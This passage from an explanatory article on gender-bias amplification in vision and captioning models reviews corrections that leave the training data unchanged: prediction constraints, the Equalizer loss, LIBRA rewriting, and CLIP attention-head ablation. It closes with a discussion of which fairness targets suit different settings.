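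Repeating the matched comparison with guidance off would show how much of the remaining amplification comes from the trained model. Neither study did this. Seshadri and colleagues never varied the guidance scale, and Kim and colleagues could not compare SD3 or FLUX.2 with their training images, which are not public.

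## What reduces amplification when the data stays the same?

Some corrections reduce amplification, or a model's use of gender, without changing the training data. This is further evidence that the data alone does not determine how much a model amplifies inequalities. Earlier examples include adjusting a model's probabilities, training it to hide gender, weakening the guidance in image generators, and averaging answers over male and female versions of a biography.

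However, a successful fix does not show what caused the problem. For example, relabeling some cooks as men when their predicted gender is uncertain will offset an excess of women, whether that excess came from the photographs, the training or the decision rule.

### Correcting a whole collection at once

Zhao and colleagues proposed the first correction in the same 2017 paper in which they measured amplification. It leaves the trained model alone and changes only how the final answers are chosen. For each verb, the answers must satisfy

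b\* − γ ≤ men / (men + women) ≤ b\* + γ

Here "men" and "women" are how many men and women the model labels with the verb, b\* is men's share for that verb in the training data, and γ is a margin, set at 0.05. Men were 33% of the cooks in the training data, so their share of the predicted cooks must lie between 28% and 38%. Within these limits, the method looks for the predictions with the highest total score across all the test photographs.

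Searching every combination of answers for thousands of photographs is impractical. Zhao and colleagues therefore used Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces each limit with a penalty λ for breaking it:

1. All penalties start at zero, and the model labels every photograph as usual.
2. For each limit, the method measures the violation and changes the penalty to max(0, λ + 0.1 × violation).
3. The model labels every photograph again, with the penalties included in the scores.
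4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until every limit holds or 100 rounds have passed.

Suppose the model labels 100 people as cooking, and 16 of them are men. The lower limit is 28 men, so the violation is 12 and λ rises to 1.2. The limit can also be written as 0.28 × women − 0.72 × men ≤ 0, so in the next round the score for each "woman cooking" answer falls by 0.28λ and the score for each "man cooking" answer rises by 0.72λ. "Man" therefore gains λ relative to "woman", and a cook's label changes from "woman" to "man" only if the two scores were less than λ apart. The penalty keeps growing until enough labels have changed to meet the limit. Some photographs may also switch to or from "cooking" itself.

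| Test photographs | imSitu, before | imSitu, after | COCO, before | COCO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean amplification | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| Verbs or objects over five points from the training rate | 149 | 102 | 38 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 24.14% | 24.01% | 45.40% | 45.38% |

Adjusting the predictions after training, without changing the model, reduced amplification by 40.5% on imSitu and 47.5% on COCO, with almost no loss of accuracy. A large part of the amplification therefore came from predictions where the model had scored another answer almost as highly.

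The correction was far from complete. Men's share of the predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%, well below the 28% minimum. The method worked worst for verbs with little imbalance in training, probably because it applies the same penalty to every photograph, regardless of content. The margin also permits an excess of five percentage points, more than the original mean amplification in either collection. Because the limits apply in both directions, the method also restores majorities that the model had shrunk, which raises the mean.

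The method needs the whole test set at once because a share cannot be calculated from one photograph, so the label for one person can depend on who else is in the set. In *Women also Snowboard*, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) object to this and to the assumption that new photographs have the same gender balance as the training set. If half the cooks in a new collection were men and a model labeled all of them correctly, the correction would change the labels of at least 12 of every 100 cooks from man to woman. Even when the assumption holds, the correction only returns the model's labels to the level of inequality in the training data.

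### Basing the gender word on the person

Burns and colleagues wanted a captioning model to judge each photograph separately. Their method, the Equalizer, adds two terms to the ordinary training loss:

total loss = caption loss + 10 × confusion loss + confidence loss

The confusion loss uses a copy of each training photograph in which the person is covered with a patch of the image's average color. It is the difference between the model's probabilities for "woman" and "man", so it is zero when the model finds them equally likely. The confidence loss uses the uncovered photograph. For a photograph of a woman, it is the probability of "man" divided by the probability of "woman", and for a man it is the reverse. The model can still use neutral words, since giving "woman" 50%, "man" 20% and "person" 30% for a photograph of a woman results in a confidence loss of only 0.4.

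They compared the Equalizer with an ordinary model trained on the same COCO photographs and captions.

| Gender in the caption | Women, ordinary model | Women, Equalizer | Men, ordinary model | Men, Equalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46.3% | 57.4% | 75.1% | 59.0% |
| Wrong | 34.1% | 13.0% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| Not stated | 19.6% | 29.6% | 20.7% | 36.4% |

The test photographs showed about three men for every woman, so about 25% of the captions that state a gender should describe women. Based on the rates in the table, the share would be about 19% for the ordinary model and 27% for the Equalizer. The Equalizer therefore slightly overcorrected the ordinary model's exaggeration of the male majority.

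In this experiment, changing the training with the Equalizer cut the overall error rate from 12.83% to 7.02%. Resampling the data so that the model saw equal numbers of women and men, but training it in the ordinary way, gave an error rate of 12.85%. However, the Equalizer also used the outlines of people in the photographs, which the ordinary model did not have. The Equalizer's captions matched human ones slightly less well, scoring 24.3 instead of 25.2 on a standard measure of caption quality.

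### How the Equalizer moved the bias

These results concern only the gender word. Using LIC, Hirota and colleagues found that the Equalizer made the rest of the caption reveal more about gender, raising the score by 4.6 points. *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (2023) reports a similar increase in a second test, from 1.4 to 6.8, while gender errors fell from 14.6% to 7.8%.

Hirota (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Societal Bias in Image Captioning*, attributes the result to the Equalizer addressing bias in only one direction. It stops the surroundings from influencing the gender word, but not gender from influencing the rest of the caption. Captioning models write one word at a time, so after writing "man", a model can still add a suit or tie that the person is not wearing.

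Part of the increase in LIC may come from naming gender correctly more often. Suppose the rest of a caption fits the stereotype for its gender word 80% of the time. If the gender word is right 87% of the time, the rest of the caption points to the person's real gender 72% of the time. At 92%, this rises to 75%, although the stereotypes attached to each word are the same. Among the nine models that Hirota and colleagues tested, the one with the most gender errors (14.3%) also had the lowest LIC, and the one with the fewest (1.4%) had the second highest.

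Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, measured bias in each direction separately, on a scale of 100 where zero is the level of the human captions. From object to gender, a plain captioning model scored 27.4 and one with the Equalizer scored 25.5. From gender to object, they scored −43.7 and −8.9. Nair and colleagues conclude that the Equalizer made the second bias worse. But both models showed less of this bias than the human captions, although the one with the Equalizer was much closer to the human level. Their plain model was also not the one Hirota and colleagues used for comparison, so differences in training may have contributed.

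Correcting captions after a model generates them can avoid this trade-off. LIBRA, the method introduced in *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, leaves the captioning model unchanged and adds a second model that rewrites its captions. To train the second model, the researchers made human captions more stereotyped. They swapped the gender word where the rest of the sentence suggested the other gender, and replaced other words with ones that made the gender easier to guess. The second model learned to restore the original captions from these versions and the photographs. On the captioning model used for the second Equalizer test, LIBRA reduced LIC from 1.4 to 0.4 and gender errors from 14.6% to 5.1%. However, the data did not stay entirely the same, because the second model learned from the altered captions.

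### Attention heads in CLIP

Other researchers change particular parts of a trained model. CLIP labels a photograph by comparing its representation of the photograph with its representations of possible descriptions. In versions built on transformers, the photograph's representation is a sum that includes a term from each attention head. Researchers can replace one head's term with its average over all photographs, which removes whatever that head adds about a particular photograph.

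In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) studied a version of CLIP with 384 attention heads, using 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. They compared each head's contributions with CLIP's representations of occupations and of phrases such as "feminine face", and identified four heads that seemed to carry gender. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how strongly gender was linked to the predicted occupation among people with the same true occupation. Averaging out the four heads reduced this link from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Averaging out four random heads from the same layers left the link unchanged on average.

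The effect was much larger for doctors. The original model recognized 37.2% of the male doctors but only 13.4% of the female ones, and labeled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses. After the change, it recognized 38.3% of the men and 29.6% of the women. The photographs showed almost equal numbers of male and female doctors, so women's share of the correctly recognized doctors rose from 26% to 43%. A single head accounted for 87% of the reduction in bias for doctors.

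The change also lowered accuracy for nurses by 5.4 percentage points, and accuracy fell for seven of the 19 occupations with significant gender differences. Averaging out the most important head slightly increased age bias among guards. Yasser and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to diagnose bias rather than cure it. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias in language models can likewise worsen others, and notes that researchers often fail to measure the biases they did not target.

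Yeo and colleagues averaged out some of CLIP's attention heads and strengthened others. To choose the heads, they used photographs of people whose gender goes against the stereotype for their occupation, and compared those that CLIP labeled correctly with those it got wrong. They averaged out the heads that contributed more to the mistakes, which presumably carried gender. They then used a language model's descriptions of how the occupations differ visually to strengthen the heads that contributed more to the correct answers, which presumably carried the occupation.

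The table gives the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, for three sizes of CLIP, smallest first. The photographs were artificial.

| Correction | Ten most biased occupations | All tested occupations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 / 54.7 / 67.7 | 16.3 / 12.9 / 15.2 |
| Averaging out the gender heads only | 43.9 / 43.7 / 59.5 | 10.9 / 10.7 / 12.4 |
| Both steps | 10.0 / 18.0 / 27.4 | 9.4 / 9.8 / 10.1 |
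| Both steps, applied to random heads | 30.5 / 35.3 / 33.4 | 12.2 / 14.6 / 15.0 |

The method greatly reduced the gaps for the ten most biased occupations, but changing random heads also reduced them considerably. Yeo and colleagues chose these occupations because their gaps were the largest, so almost any disturbance to the model was likely to shrink them. The average gap across all occupations is a better guide. Both steps reduced it by 24% to 42%, while changing random heads clearly helped only the smallest model. The method needs some photographs with gender labels, but CLIP could supply the labels itself with 99% accuracy, and the correction then worked equally well.

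Neither study compared CLIP's answers with the rates in its training data, so neither measured amplification. They do show that differences in how well a model recognizes men and women can depend on a few attention heads, which developers can change without new data. The heads may still have learned the association from the training data.

*ViD* (2026) changes how image and text influence each other inside vision-language models. Its results show that a bias score can also mislead when coverage is low. On 5,000 photographs balanced by gender, letting attention run from image to text gave a score of 0.991, where 1 means no bias, with coverage of 95.8%. Letting attention run from text to image also scored well, but coverage was only 0.2%, so we can learn almost nothing about the model from that score.

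### Whether to aim for the training rate

Zhao and colleagues call b\* the "desired" gender ratio, so a developer could set it to an equal split instead of the training rate. This would cause errors in labeling photographs. If 67 of 100 cooks are women, a model that must label exactly 50 cooks as women has to label at least 17 women as men.

But the training rate is only a substitute for labelling each person correctly, and it stops being useful when the gender balance changes. Burns and colleagues also tested their captioning models on 500 photographs of women and 500 of men. The ordinary model got the gender wrong in 19.3% of captions, compared with 8.1% for the Equalizer, which is not designed to match any particular ratio of women to men.

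The problem is more serious when the labels record past decisions about people, such as whom a company hired, because matching the training rate may then repeat discrimination. *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics with EU Non-Discrimination Laws* (2023) discusses Wachter and colleagues' distinction between bias-preserving and bias-transforming fairness measures. Bias-preserving measures use the outcomes in the data as the standard. Bias-transforming measures compare how often each group receives a favorable decision, and require people to decide explicitly which biases a system should have. Wachter and colleagues prefer bias-transforming measures for pursuing the aims of European non-discrimination law. According to *Privilege Scores* (2025), bias-preserving methods assume that there is no discrimination in the world the data describes.

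According to *Tiny, always-on and fragile* (2022), bias-preserving measures are enough when the labels can be known exactly, when there is no historic bias, when the law justifies a known difference, or when developers want to reproduce a bias to study it. Recognizing whether someone is cooking comes close to the first case, but past hiring decisions usually fit none of the four.

The data alone may not show which case applies. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) points out that choosing a suitable measure requires knowing how a dataset is biased, but the dataset may be the only record available. If a company hired a smaller share of its female applicants than of its male applicants, its records might not show whether the applicants differed in experience or the managers discriminated. Requiring equal rates could ignore a real difference in experience, while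 matching the rate in the training data could preserve discrimination.

An image generator asked for "a cook" usually has no correct gender to match. The share of women among cooks in its training images reflects which pictures people put online and how they captioned them, so developers have little reason to aim for it. They might prefer the share in the workforce or an equal split. If 67% of the cooks in the training images were women and the generator drew women 84% of the time, removing all the amplification would bring it only halfway to an equal split.
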